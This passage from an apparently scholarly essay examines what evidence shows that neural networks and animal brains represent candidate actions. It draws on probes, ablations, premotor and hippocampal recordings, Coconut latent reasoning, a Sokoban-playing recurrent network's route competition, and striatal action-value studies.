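A feature that records legal moves could satisfy all three of Harding's criteria. A probe could read legality from it, removing that information could make the network play illegal moves, and the feature could sometimes mark an illegal move as legal. But a network that used the same feature to pick out moves and score each one could also pass these tests. The criteria can therefore show that a network represents legality and uses it, but not whether the network treats it as a fact or as a list of options. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a feature forms inside a model from the claim that later computation uses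 it. For candidate actions, the second claim also needs to specify the kind of use.

It is also hard to say when a network misrepresents an option. Harding's criteria concern properties of the input that each have a correct label, but a chess position doesn't determine whether it is correct to consider the move Ne5. If the label were the move the network eventually plays, every option it considered and rejected would count as an error.

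Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain anything and so needn't be a condition, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant when the question is whether a model has beliefs. The 2025 paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. Tying the claim to a task seems right for candidate actions, because the same list of moves holds options when the task is choosing a move and facts when the task is checking one.

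### Two miniature networks

Two tiny, made-up networks illustrate what the difference in use would mean for an experiment, but they are not evidence about any trained network. Each receives a position with three legal moves.

The masking network has a mark m(i) for each move, equal to 1 if the move is legal and 0 if it isn't. It divides the probability equally among the legal moves:

p(i) = m(i) / Σⱼ m(j)

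Each of the three moves therefore gets a probability of 1/3. The scoring network has a slot for each legal move, and the separate values attached to these slots are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. A later step in the network compares the values of the active slots and picks the second move, which has the highest value.

| | Masking network | Scoring network |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1/3 for each move | Picks the second move |
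| Delete the second move's mark or slot | 1/2 for each of the other two | Picks the third move |
| Lower the second move's value to 0.1 | Impossible, as there is no separate value | Picks the third move, with the second slot still active |

Deleting the mark or slot stops both networks from playing the second move and changes what they do with the others. Such an ablation therefore shows that a network depends on the feature, but not whether the feature is a description or a candidate. Changing the value is more informative, because in the scoring network the second move remains available but loses the comparison, and restoring its value to 0.7 makes the network choose it again.

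The effect of adding a move on the others can also mislead. In the masking network, adding a fourth legal move lowers the probability of each of the first three from 1/3 to 1/4 only because probabilities must add up to 1, though this can look like competition between options. In the scoring network, adding a fourth move with a value of 0.3 changes nothing, while one with a value of 0.9 is chosen.

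The mark in the masking network can be lowered, but doing so weakens the network's only record that the move is legal. Setting the second mark to 0.1 gives probabilities of about 47.6%, 4.8% and 47.6%. This looks like a lower evaluation of the second move, but no other part of the network still represents that move as fully available.

Trained networks may not represent a move's availability separately from its quality. A single activation could encode both, so that 0.7 meant "available and fairly good". Lowering it to 0.1 might then make the network treat the move as a poor option or as barely available, and the output could change in the same way in both cases.

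## Evidence from several options represented at once

A network that compares options has to represent some actions it doesn't take. To pass the test for rival options, the network should represent at least two possible actions on a single input, at once or in turn, before it chooses between them. The activity representing those actions should also change as the network chooses. For instance, if a chess network is choosing between Ne5 and Bg2, it should have a signal for each move, and the signal for Bg2 should fade or lose its influence once the network settles on Ne5.

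No single source states the test in this general form. It is reconstructed from experimental practice, mostly that of neuroscientists who study how animals choose between movements. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) make one part of it explicit in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*. They recorded neural activity in rats running towards a fork in a maze, and reasoned that any activity representing the arm a rat didn't take must represent a possible future. That seems right, but a possible future needn't be an option the rat is considering.

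### How the test can mislead

A representation of facts about several actions can look like a representation of several options. For example, a network can represent that five moves are legal, even though it will play at most one of them. The masking network described earlier represents several moves in this way, and Othello-GPT represents many legal moves at once. Checking whether the representation changes while the network chooses helps somewhat, because choosing a move doesn't change which moves were legal. But a network might stop representing legality after using it, so a signal that fades isn't conclusive evidence that the network was representing options.

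Uncertainty about the next output is harder to rule out. The chess networks that Monroe and colleagues trained predict human moves, and people differ, so such a network may give two moves 40% each because they are equally popular. If later layers detect evidence that the player is a beginner, one probability will rise and the other will fall. This looks the same as a competition between options, even though the network is only improving a forecast.

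Averaging over many inputs can make two options seem to be represented at once when they never were. Suppose an animal plans to reach left on 50 trials and right on another 50. Cells that prefer the planned direction fire 20 times a second, and cells that prefer the opposite direction fire 4 times a second, their resting rate. Averaged over all 100 trials, the left-preferring and right-preferring cells both fire 12 times a second. This is above their resting rate, so both directions seem to be active together, though they weren't on any single trial. The same could happen if a researcher pooled chess positions that each have two promising lines of play.

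The test can also miss real candidates. The simple chess engine described earlier tries its moves one at a time, so a snapshot of the board it is scoring would show only one of them. A researcher has to follow the computation over time, or through successive layers, to find the others. A system that accepts the first option to pass some check may never represent a second one.

### Monkeys with two possible targets

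The main evidence in neuroscientists' long-running debate over the averaging problem comes from the dorsal premotor cortex, a brain region that helps prepare arm movements. Each cell there tends to fire most before reaches in a particular direction. In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005), Cisek and Kalaska showed monkeys two possible targets and later identified the correct one with a cue that carried no spatial information. Of the direction-tuned cells involved in the task, 43% fired if one of the targets was near their preferred direction. Across the population, this produced two sustained signals, one for each target. After the cue, the signal for the correct target grew and the other was suppressed. When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity also predicted which way they would reach.

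Taken at face value, this evidence fully passes the test. However, studies of this period recorded with single electrodes, so they had to combine many trials to measure the activity of a population of cells. *Motor planning under uncertainty* points out that the combined activity would look the same whether the monkeys planned for both targets at once or for one target on some trials and the other on the rest.

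Cisek and Kalaska used a control to test whether the monkeys were planning both reaches or guessing one target. They measured how often a cell's activity exceeded its median level from trials where the targets lay at right angles to its preferred direction. Activity should exceed that level about half the time if the monkey guesses one target at random, and nearly always if the monkey plans both reaches. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, repeated this analysis with two other monkeys and again seemed to find two plans. They then simulated monkeys that only ever planned one reach. The control gave the correct result when the simulated guesses were random, but falsely indicated two plans when the guesses strongly favoured one target, because a cell preferring that target fires on almost every trial, including those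 where the cue later selects the other target.

To avoid averaging, the researchers used arrays of 96 electrodes, which recorded more than a hundred neurons at once. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of the screen for about a second, vanished briefly, and then one reappeared as the cue. The researchers reduced the population's activity at each moment of each trial to ten numbers. They used trials with only one target to find what these numbers looked like when a monkey was planning each reach. On trials with two targets, they then measured how close the activity came to each of the two plans and combined the results into an index. The index is 0 when the activity resembles at most one plan and approaches 1 when it resembles both.

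In simulations of two plans at once, the index exceeded 0.2 in 84% of cases for one monkey and 87% for the other. In the real data, it exceeded 0.2 in only 6% and 3% of cases, hardly more than the 3% and 1% on single-target trials. The monkeys did favour some targets over others. In one session, when the choice was between left and right, 88% of the early activity indicated a plan to reach right, and the monkey went right on 11 of the 16 trials with no cue to the correct target.

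This is strong evidence that these monkeys planned one reach at a time, because the simulations show that the method would have detected two plans at once. It doesn't prove that Cisek and Kalaska's monkeys did the same. Dekleva and colleagues note that their own task required no memorization and set loose time limits, which may have encouraged a simpler strategy. They also note that long training might lead monkeys to hold two plans at once.

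A single early plan can still be a represented candidate action, even though the alternative wasn't represented at the same time. The early plan specified a reach, which the monkey could keep or drop when the cue pointed to the other target. On over 90% of the trials where a monkey chose wrongly, it either kept its initial plan throughout or switched to the correct one and then switched back.

Behavioural experiments also provide evidence for parallel plans in people. In *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements*, participants had two potential targets, one of which they could reach equally well with the wrist turned either way. They tended to prepare the wrist position that also suited the other target, and they started and finished moving sooner when the wrist positions for the two targets were compatible. Both targets evidently affected how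 participants prepared before the choice. But preparing a single posture that suits both targets might produce the same results as preparing two separate reaches.

Two simultaneous signals in the premotor cortex could still reflect uncertainty about the goal rather than two separate plans. *Hedging Your Bets* proposes that the whole activity pattern represents a belief about which goal will be correct. A later brain area would then use this belief to produce a single policy for moving. On this view, the signal for the rejected target fades because the cue has made that target less likely, not because a comparison between plans ruled it out.

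### Rats approaching a fork

In Kay and colleagues' study, rats had to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze from memory. The researchers analysed 1,756 cells from the hippocampus, which contains the place cells mentioned earlier, in 12 rats. As a rat ran towards the fork, cells for the left and right arms often took turns firing, in time with a brain rhythm of about eight cycles a second. The hippocampus would represent one arm for about 125 milliseconds, then the other.

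To check this across the population, they decoded a position from all the recorded activity and looked for periods in which the decoded position switched between left and right over at least four successive cycles. They found 141 such periods, of which 93 were unlikely to be due to chance when compared with shuffled cycles from the same recording session. Activity representing the arm the rat did not choose came mainly in the second half of each cycle, when the hippocampus represents places further along a path.

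A method that required both arms to be represented at the same instant would miss this alternation, and averaging over a second or so would make the two arms look simultaneous. The unchosen arm is clearly represented, but the evidence does not connect it to the choice, because the decoded activity did not reliably predict which way the rat would go. Skipping every other cycle, which is how alternation appears in a single cell, was more common as rats approached the fork than after they had passed it. This suggests that the alternation has some connection to choosing, but not that the rat uses it to choose.

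In *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, some of the same researchers later interpreted the alternation more broadly, as a sign that the hippocampus represents alternatives to what is happening. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) found that activity in the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, sweeps ahead of the animal to the left and right on alternate cycles even while the animal explores open space. The alternation might therefore be a general way of sampling the surroundings, which would make it less like deliberation. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* offers a possible mechanism, in which cells respond less for a while after being active, which lets the other side take over.

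In the most recent reply, *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) simulated an animal in a T-shaped maze. Its entorhinal activity swept ahead, alternating between 20 degrees to the left and 20 degrees to the right regardless of the walls. Standard decoding of the simulated place cells made these sweeps look like trips down the left and right arms. In existing recordings from the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, they found the same alternation while animals were returning from an arm, when the correct route was fixed, and at corners with only one way to go, with the entorhinal activity preceding the hippocampal activity.

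These results considerably weaken the case that the alternation represents options under consideration. An animal may still use the sweeps when it has a choice, and Nakano and colleagues dispute only that the sweeps specifically reflect planning or decision-making. But a signal for an unchosen action is much less informative if it also appears when there is no choice. The equivalent check for a chess network would be to look for the supposed candidate moves in positions with only one legal move.

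### Several reasoning steps in one vector

Language models usually reason by writing out intermediate steps in words. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced an alternative called Coconut. The model feeds the activations from its last layer back in as its next input, and each of these vectors is called a continuous thought. Since a continuous thought doesn't have to correspond to a single word, it could in principle represent several possible next steps at once. Here the "actions" are steps of reasoning, such as following one fact rather than another.

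They trained the small language model GPT-2 on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories. In one example, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The step from "dax" to "wug" leads to the answer, while the step to "zug" is a dead end. They first trained the model on the full reasoning in words, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, one more at each stage.

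To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one or two of them and made it continue in words. In one puzzle with four possible first steps, the most probable after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows a different first step, "grimpus". Across the test set, probability was more concentrated after the second thought than after the first, when it was spread over several steps. The researchers interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores all the branches of a problem one level at a time, and treated the probabilities as estimates of how promising each branch was.

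The pattern resembles what the test for rival options requires, but it consists of probabilities for the model's next words, so uncertainty would explain it equally well. The paper's own comparisons also give a reason for doubt. Coconut answered 97.0% of the puzzles correctly. A version trained in the same stages, but with a blank "pause" symbol replacing each thought, reached 96.6%, and one with no thoughts at all reached 95.5%. The thoughts seemed to help with school mathematics problems, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the pause version 24.1%, but the evidence for search came from the ProsQA puzzles.

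Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed in theory how a two-layer transformer could carry out such a search. Roughly, each thought is the average of the vectors for every category that the model can reach in a given number of steps:

h(i) = (1/|V(i)|) Σ e(v), summed over every v in V(i)

Here V(i) is the set of categories reachable in i steps, and e(v) is the vector for category v. One step from "dax", the thought would be half "wug" and half "zug". The next step follows every available link from both. At the end, the model only has to check which of the two offered answers its thought contains. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) suggests why training might lead to this. In a simplified model, the quantity that controls how strongly the network follows a link stays bounded during training, so the network continues to represent several paths at once.

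This is search in the computer scientist's sense, but it isn't obviously a comparison of options. "Wug and zug are reachable from dax" is a fact about the puzzle, much like a list of legal moves. The idealized network's search reaches nothing useful beyond "zug", but the network never scores "zug" against "wug" or rejects it.

### Removing the thoughts

In 2026 several groups tested whether trained models depend on these thoughts. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the thoughts and measured accuracy on ProsQA. They tested language models pretrained on ordinary text before the Coconut training, and small transformers trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles.

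| Model | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, already trained on text | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, already trained on text | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Two layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Twelve layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

They also decoded which categories each thought represented most strongly. In GPT-2 the final answer dominated from the start, so the model had apparently computed it while processing the question and then copied it from thought to thought. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next step was strongest, but dead ends like "zug" kept a substantial share, and the shares changed from one thought to the next.

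The GPT-2 result damages the original claim because it comes from the same model and task that Hao and colleagues used. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) likewise found that Coconut settles on its answer early. It attributes the apparent tree search to how Hao and colleagues tested the model, which was to mix continuous thoughts with written steps as in its earlier training. It also notes that nobody had shown the model needed those steps to solve the puzzles. However, the GPT-2 result concerns only the thoughts that pass from one run of the network to the next. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have moved the steps inside a single run, which their experiments did not examine.

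Soft Thinking, another way of mixing options, also failed. It gives an ordinary language model a weighted blend of several words as its next input, without further training. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced a blend with its most probable word in the model QwQ-32B, the internal activations before and after the swap had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means exactly the same direction. One word already dominated most of the blends, and in the rest, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) had already reported that models rely mainly on the top-ranked word in these blends.

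Other results are less one-sided. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, intervened on one thought at a time and found that a model's output can favour an answer well before its internal representation settles on one. An early preference in the output therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped representing the alternatives. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that Coconut's reasoning pattern collapsed when the model was run, and had to modify the method before testing for breadth-first search. Failures of the original version are therefore weaker evidence against the idea in general.

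*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that considers options one after another. The model applies its layers repeatedly, and its state can be decoded after each round. It seems to explore several candidates, settle provisionally on one that is superficially similar to what is needed, and sometimes reverse that decision. Decoding the state only once would miss these changes. But the decoded answer could also change from A to B because the model's estimate improved, so decoding alone doesn't show that the model considered A and rejected it.

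Two further studies address what would count as evidence. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses the pause version of Coconut, which never feeds its thoughts back, as a control for internal patterns as well as accuracy. If this version shows the same search-like pattern, the pattern isn't sufficient evidence that the feedback causes a search. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) uses chess to test the assumption that a model consults its continuous thoughts like a scratchpad, and argues that the network's trained weights matter more.

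The transformers trained from scratch are the best evidence that one vector can hold several options, but removing whole thoughts shows only that the model needs something in them, which might be "wug" and not "zug". The decoded shares also combine many puzzles, so some thoughts might hold only "wug" and others only "zug", which is Dekleva and colleagues' problem again. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the model would then often follow a dead end, and its accuracy is high. Unlike a monkey's brain, a network gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so researchers can examine a single puzzle without averaging away noise. They could follow "zug" through successive thoughts, remove only its share from one of them, and see whether the model's next step changes. If "zug" is a live option, strengthening it early enough should sometimes make the model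 follow the dead end.

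## Evidence from options that are scored and then chosen

In the maze experiment, activity representing the arm a rat didn't take had no clear link to the rat's choice. A score can link a represented action to the choice. To pass the test for scoring, a network must tie each represented action to a predicted result or a value, and its choice must change when that value changes. Suppose a chess network gives Ne5 a value of 0.7 and Bg2 a value of 0.5, and plays Ne5. It should play Bg2 instead if we lower the value of Ne5 to 0.4 or raise the value of Bg2 to 0.8.

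Passing this test is the strongest evidence that a network represents candidate actions. A value used to choose between moves is useful only if a later step can still reject some of them, as the definition of a represented candidate action requires. Representing several moves at once is weaker evidence, because a network may do so when they are all legal or when it is uncertain which will come next.

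The test must also show that the values affect the choice. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the value of an action is the total future reward the system can expect after taking it. Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that a linear probe could read the relative values of actions from language models acting as agents, even in states where the model preferred a worse action. They call this a dissociation between value and policy. They also learned an edit to the activations from how activations naturally differ when action values differ. A controller that used the probe to guide this edit improved the agents' results. So activations that vary with value can affect the choice, although the edit may also have changed other things that vary with value.

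Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a network can represent candidate actions and still fail. If it takes the first option that passes some check, it has no values to find. If it combines an option's availability and quality into one quantity, researchers can't change the option's value separately. Training may also give a network no reason to rank moves, as with Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games.

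### A network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence of scoring inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. A good player therefore has to work out a box's route before pushing it.

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no search program and no built-in model of the game, and it learns only from rewards and penalties, such as 10 points for solving a level and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, which are maps with one activation for every square of the board. The network updates the channels with kernels, small tables of weights used to compute a square's new activation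 from the old activations on and around it. The same kernels apply to every square. Before each move, the three layers run three times, in rounds called ticks. The channels carry over from one move to the next.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the DRC they trained solved 4.7% more levels when they made it stand still for the first six steps of each level. Without this pause, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few steps. The pause removed about 75% of these early circles, so the circles probably gave the network time to compute. Extra time would help a network that compares routes, but also one that gradually works out a single route.

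### Plans that a probe can read and change

To see what the network computes in that time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on their own DRC. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after each episode had ended.

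The probes were very simple, with 160 parameters each, and read only the activations at the square they were making a prediction about. They did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations. When drawn as arrows on the board, the activation probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. In others, the arrows changed which target a box was heading for. Bush and colleagues took such revisions as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. However, they called this evidence qualitative, and the arrows would change in much the same way if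 the network were just correcting a mistake.

Their interventions provide firmer evidence that the plans control behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To change this, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. If w is the probe's direction and g the activations at a square, the edit is

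g′ = g + w

Bush and colleagues tested interventions on 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with directions from untrained, random probes.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
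| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

After the edit, the probes often showed a new connected plan along the long route, although the experimenters had written in only its first arrow. The network evidently builds on these activations. But the edit erases one route and starts another, while testing for scoring requires leaving both routes in place and changing how good one of them seems. The results would be the same if the network only held one plan at a time and followed whatever it contained.

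The probes were also unlikely to detect a rejected route, because their training labels recorded what the agent did and each probe gave only one answer per square. If a box could go down or right from the same square, the probe would output only the likelier direction.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe for box directions to redirect the agent. This worked in 43.7% of attempts, or 77.8% if an attempt counted as a success when any of the three alternative directions worked. They regarded this as conclusive evidence of a plan that causes behaviour. However, they could not find several plans represented at the same time, or any value used to choose between them. Another probe could predict the network's own estimate of its future reward almost perfectly from the whole board, but it was probably just counting the squares the agent would step on. The network's estimate is also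 a single number for the whole situation, not one for each option.

In one of the failed interventions, they tried to make the network push a box against a wall where it would be stuck, but it didn't. This suggests that other parts of the network can override a step written into the plan. If so, the plan is less settled than the successful interventions make it seem.

### How the network builds and compares routes

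A year later, the group found much of what had been missing by studying the network's weights instead of relying on probes. In *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), they inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 of them path channels. Of these, 20 represent boxes moving in one direction, 10 represent the agent moving in one direction, and 29 combine directions. A high activation in a box-right channel at some square roughly means "push the box right from here". The network represents a route as a chain of such activations on neighbouring squares, each pointing to the next.

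Some path channels represent roughly the next ten steps and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The second box's direction stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves into a short-term one.

To test whether the plan is stored in these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues removed what the channels had carried over from earlier steps but kept what the network could compute afresh. This lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share by 41.3%.

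The network starts a route at both ends. Kernels that read the board activate squares leading away from each box and squares leading towards each target. Other kernels then extend these fragments by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the fragments meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. Along a single row, and leaving out turns and several other details, the update for a box-right channel looks like this:

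R(x) ← R(x) + u · R(x−1) + v · R(x+1) − s(x)

R(x) is the activation at square x, x−1 is the square to its left and x+1 is the square to its right. The weight u extends the route forwards, and v extends it backwards. The term s(x) stops the route at walls, other obstacles and targets. Separate kernels turn the route by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-right to box-down. Their weights are smaller, so a route normally continues straight and turns when it can go no further.

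The same kernels also let the network abandon a route. When a wall makes the activation at the end of a route strongly negative, the extension kernels spread this negative activation back along the route, as they do positive activation, and the whole route weakens.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a level of 20 by 20 squares. Working backwards from the target, the network reached a junction where the route could continue upwards or turn. The upward route had the higher activation and suppressed the turn. It hit a wall, changed direction, and hit a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back to the junction and weakened the upward route, and the turn became active. The network extended the route that way and connected it to the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the network never abandoned the upward route,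 which went straight through the wall.

They repeated this edit across 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as choosing between routes.

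### How one direction wins

The network makes that choice through what Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions reinforce themselves and inhibit one another, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a box can go down or right, with activations of 0.60 for down and 0.50 for right. In each round, a direction's new activation is 1.2 times its current activation minus 0.5 times the other direction's, with negative results set to zero.

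| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0 |

Down wins here. If right had started at 0.70, it would have won, although both routes would have been just as open as before.

To observe this in the real network, the researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the path channels on the first tick, with similar activations at the box's square. Within the next two steps, the slightly stronger route suppressed the other. When the researchers zeroed the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active, which is good evidence that those connections produce the choice.

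It also shows why the 2024 search for simultaneous plans found none. Competing plans exist together only briefly, and they are held in separate channels for each direction, which a probe trained on the agent's eventual behaviour would tend to merge into one answer.

This mechanism appears early in training, after about 19 million of the 2 billion steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of network four more times from different random starting points. They found path channels and extension kernels every time, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of the networks. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though other kinds of network may solve Sokoban differently.

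### What the strength of a route measures

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, which assigns a value to each state or action. The analogy is good in one important respect, which is that the activations reflect a predicted consequence of taking a route. A dead end several squares along a route lowers the activation that determines whether the network takes it.

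The activations differ from estimates of reward in another respect. The researchers built a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and set the network's initial activations so that each route was two squares short of the target. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with the higher activation, and the network chose it. When the longer route started three squares short and the shorter one still started two short, the network chose the shorter one. The reward penalizes every step, so a good estimate of reward would have favoured the shorter route both times. The network normally takes short routes because they tend to connect to the target first.

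Activations also fade with distance. On very large boards, the activations representing a route fade out after 10 to 15 squares, and the network fails. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 sustained the activations and let the network solve some of these levels. A weak activation can therefore mean that a route is poor, or just that it is long and the network hasn't finished building it.

The network does not clearly pass the test for scoring, because it would be too strong to say that it represents a route and, separately, how good the route is.

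The same activation represents both a route and its value, so an edit that makes the route look worse also partly erases it. The network still satisfies the test in substance, because it represents rival routes, their strengths depend partly on what would happen along them, and changing those strengths changes which route is chosen.

### Candidate, settled plan or open route

A path activation could be a candidate, a settled plan, or a description of a route open to a box. The level with two equal routes is the most useful for deciding between these. Both routes were still open after the network had suppressed one of them, so the channels can't simply describe which routes are open. The losing route was never a settled plan either. Its activation meets all three conditions for a represented candidate action because it specified a way of moving the box, the network didn't take that route,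 and a later computation rejected it by comparing its strength with a rival's.

Once its rival has gone, the winning route is a plan rather than a candidate. The published conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), summarizes a high activation as meaning that a box at that location will be pushed in the channel's direction, which fits this later stage well. The same channels hold candidates at first and a plan afterwards, so an activation's role depends on when it is measured. The network can still revise the plan, as the backtracking example shows.

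Further along, the network has channels that extract only the agent's next move. Editing these made the agent take a different move in 98.9% to 99.7% of attempts, compared with 86.3% for the box-movement channels. The next-move channels are closer to a command, so their higher figures are not better evidence that the network represents candidate actions. A researcher who looked only for the features with the most control over behaviour would find the chosen move but miss the options it was chosen from.

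The evidence from Bush and colleagues is consistent with the network holding a plan that it can revise, but does not establish whether alternatives compete within the network. The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues shows this competition, though most clearly in specially built levels, and the network compares directions square by square instead of ranking complete solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not label 21 channels or explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

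They nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The internal search is well supported, but the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. That is harder to identify, because what makes a route strong is spread across the kernels that start, extend and stop it.

### Neurons that seem to represent the value of an action

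Neuroscientists have looked for action values in the brain for much longer, and their experience shows how easily other signals can pass for values. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, each of which brings a reward with some probability. The probabilities change from one block of trials to the next. Researchers usually assume that the animal keeps a value Q for each action and updates the value of the action it chose:

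Q(new) = Q(old) + α (R − Q(old))

R is 1 if the animal received a reward and 0 if it didn't, and α sets the speed of learning. The probability of choosing the first action then depends on the difference between the two values:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q₁ − Q₂)))

Here β sets how strongly the difference affects the choice. Researchers estimate the values from the animal's behaviour and check whether each neuron's firing follows them. If the firing is significantly related to exactly one of the two values, they label the cell an action-value neuron. In studies of the striatum, a brain region that helps with learning and choosing actions, researchers gave this label to 12–40% of neurons.

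Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, identified two flaws in this method. The first is that slow drift in firing rates can produce false positives. When they simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, independently of the task, the standard analysis labelled 42% of them action-value neurons, the same percentage as for simulated neurons that did represent action values. When they matched recordings from unrelated experiments with simulated values, the analysis mislabelled 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats.

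Action values change slowly as an animal learns, and firing rates also change slowly for many reasons, so the two often rise or fall together by chance over a few hundred trials. The statistical test treats each trial as independent, so it counts one long coincidence as hundreds of separate agreements. Adding more trials doesn't help, because it reduces the effect of independent noise but doesn't remove the drift.

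The second flaw would remain even if firing rates never drifted. An animal can learn which action to prefer without computing a value for either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that adjusted only its tendency to choose the first action after each reward or failure. They then simulated neurons whose firing followed only the probability of that choice. The standard analysis classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons. The probability rises with the estimated value of the first action and falls with that of the second, but firing is noisy, so often only one of the two relationships reaches statistical significance. The analysis wrongly treats the nonsignificant result as proof that there is no relationship.

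### The proposed controls and the replies

They propose controlling for drift by comparing a neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from other sessions. A real action-value neuron should match the values from its own session better. When they applied this control to earlier recordings from rats, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. For new experiments, they suggest randomly mixing the reward probabilities from trial to trial, marking each combination with a cue, and analysing only the trials after the animal has learned the probabilities.

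To separate values from preferences, they use the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities. Their design has four combinations:

| Reward probabilities (first action, second action) | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated across these rows. A neuron that represents a preference should follow only the difference, and one that represents how good the situation is overall should follow only the sum. A neuron that represents the value of one action should follow both. In simulations, this stricter test identified only 32% of true action-value neurons, but it misidentified only 5% of preference neurons and 0.2% of drifting ones as action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that the test still can't exclude every other quantity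 a neuron might represent.

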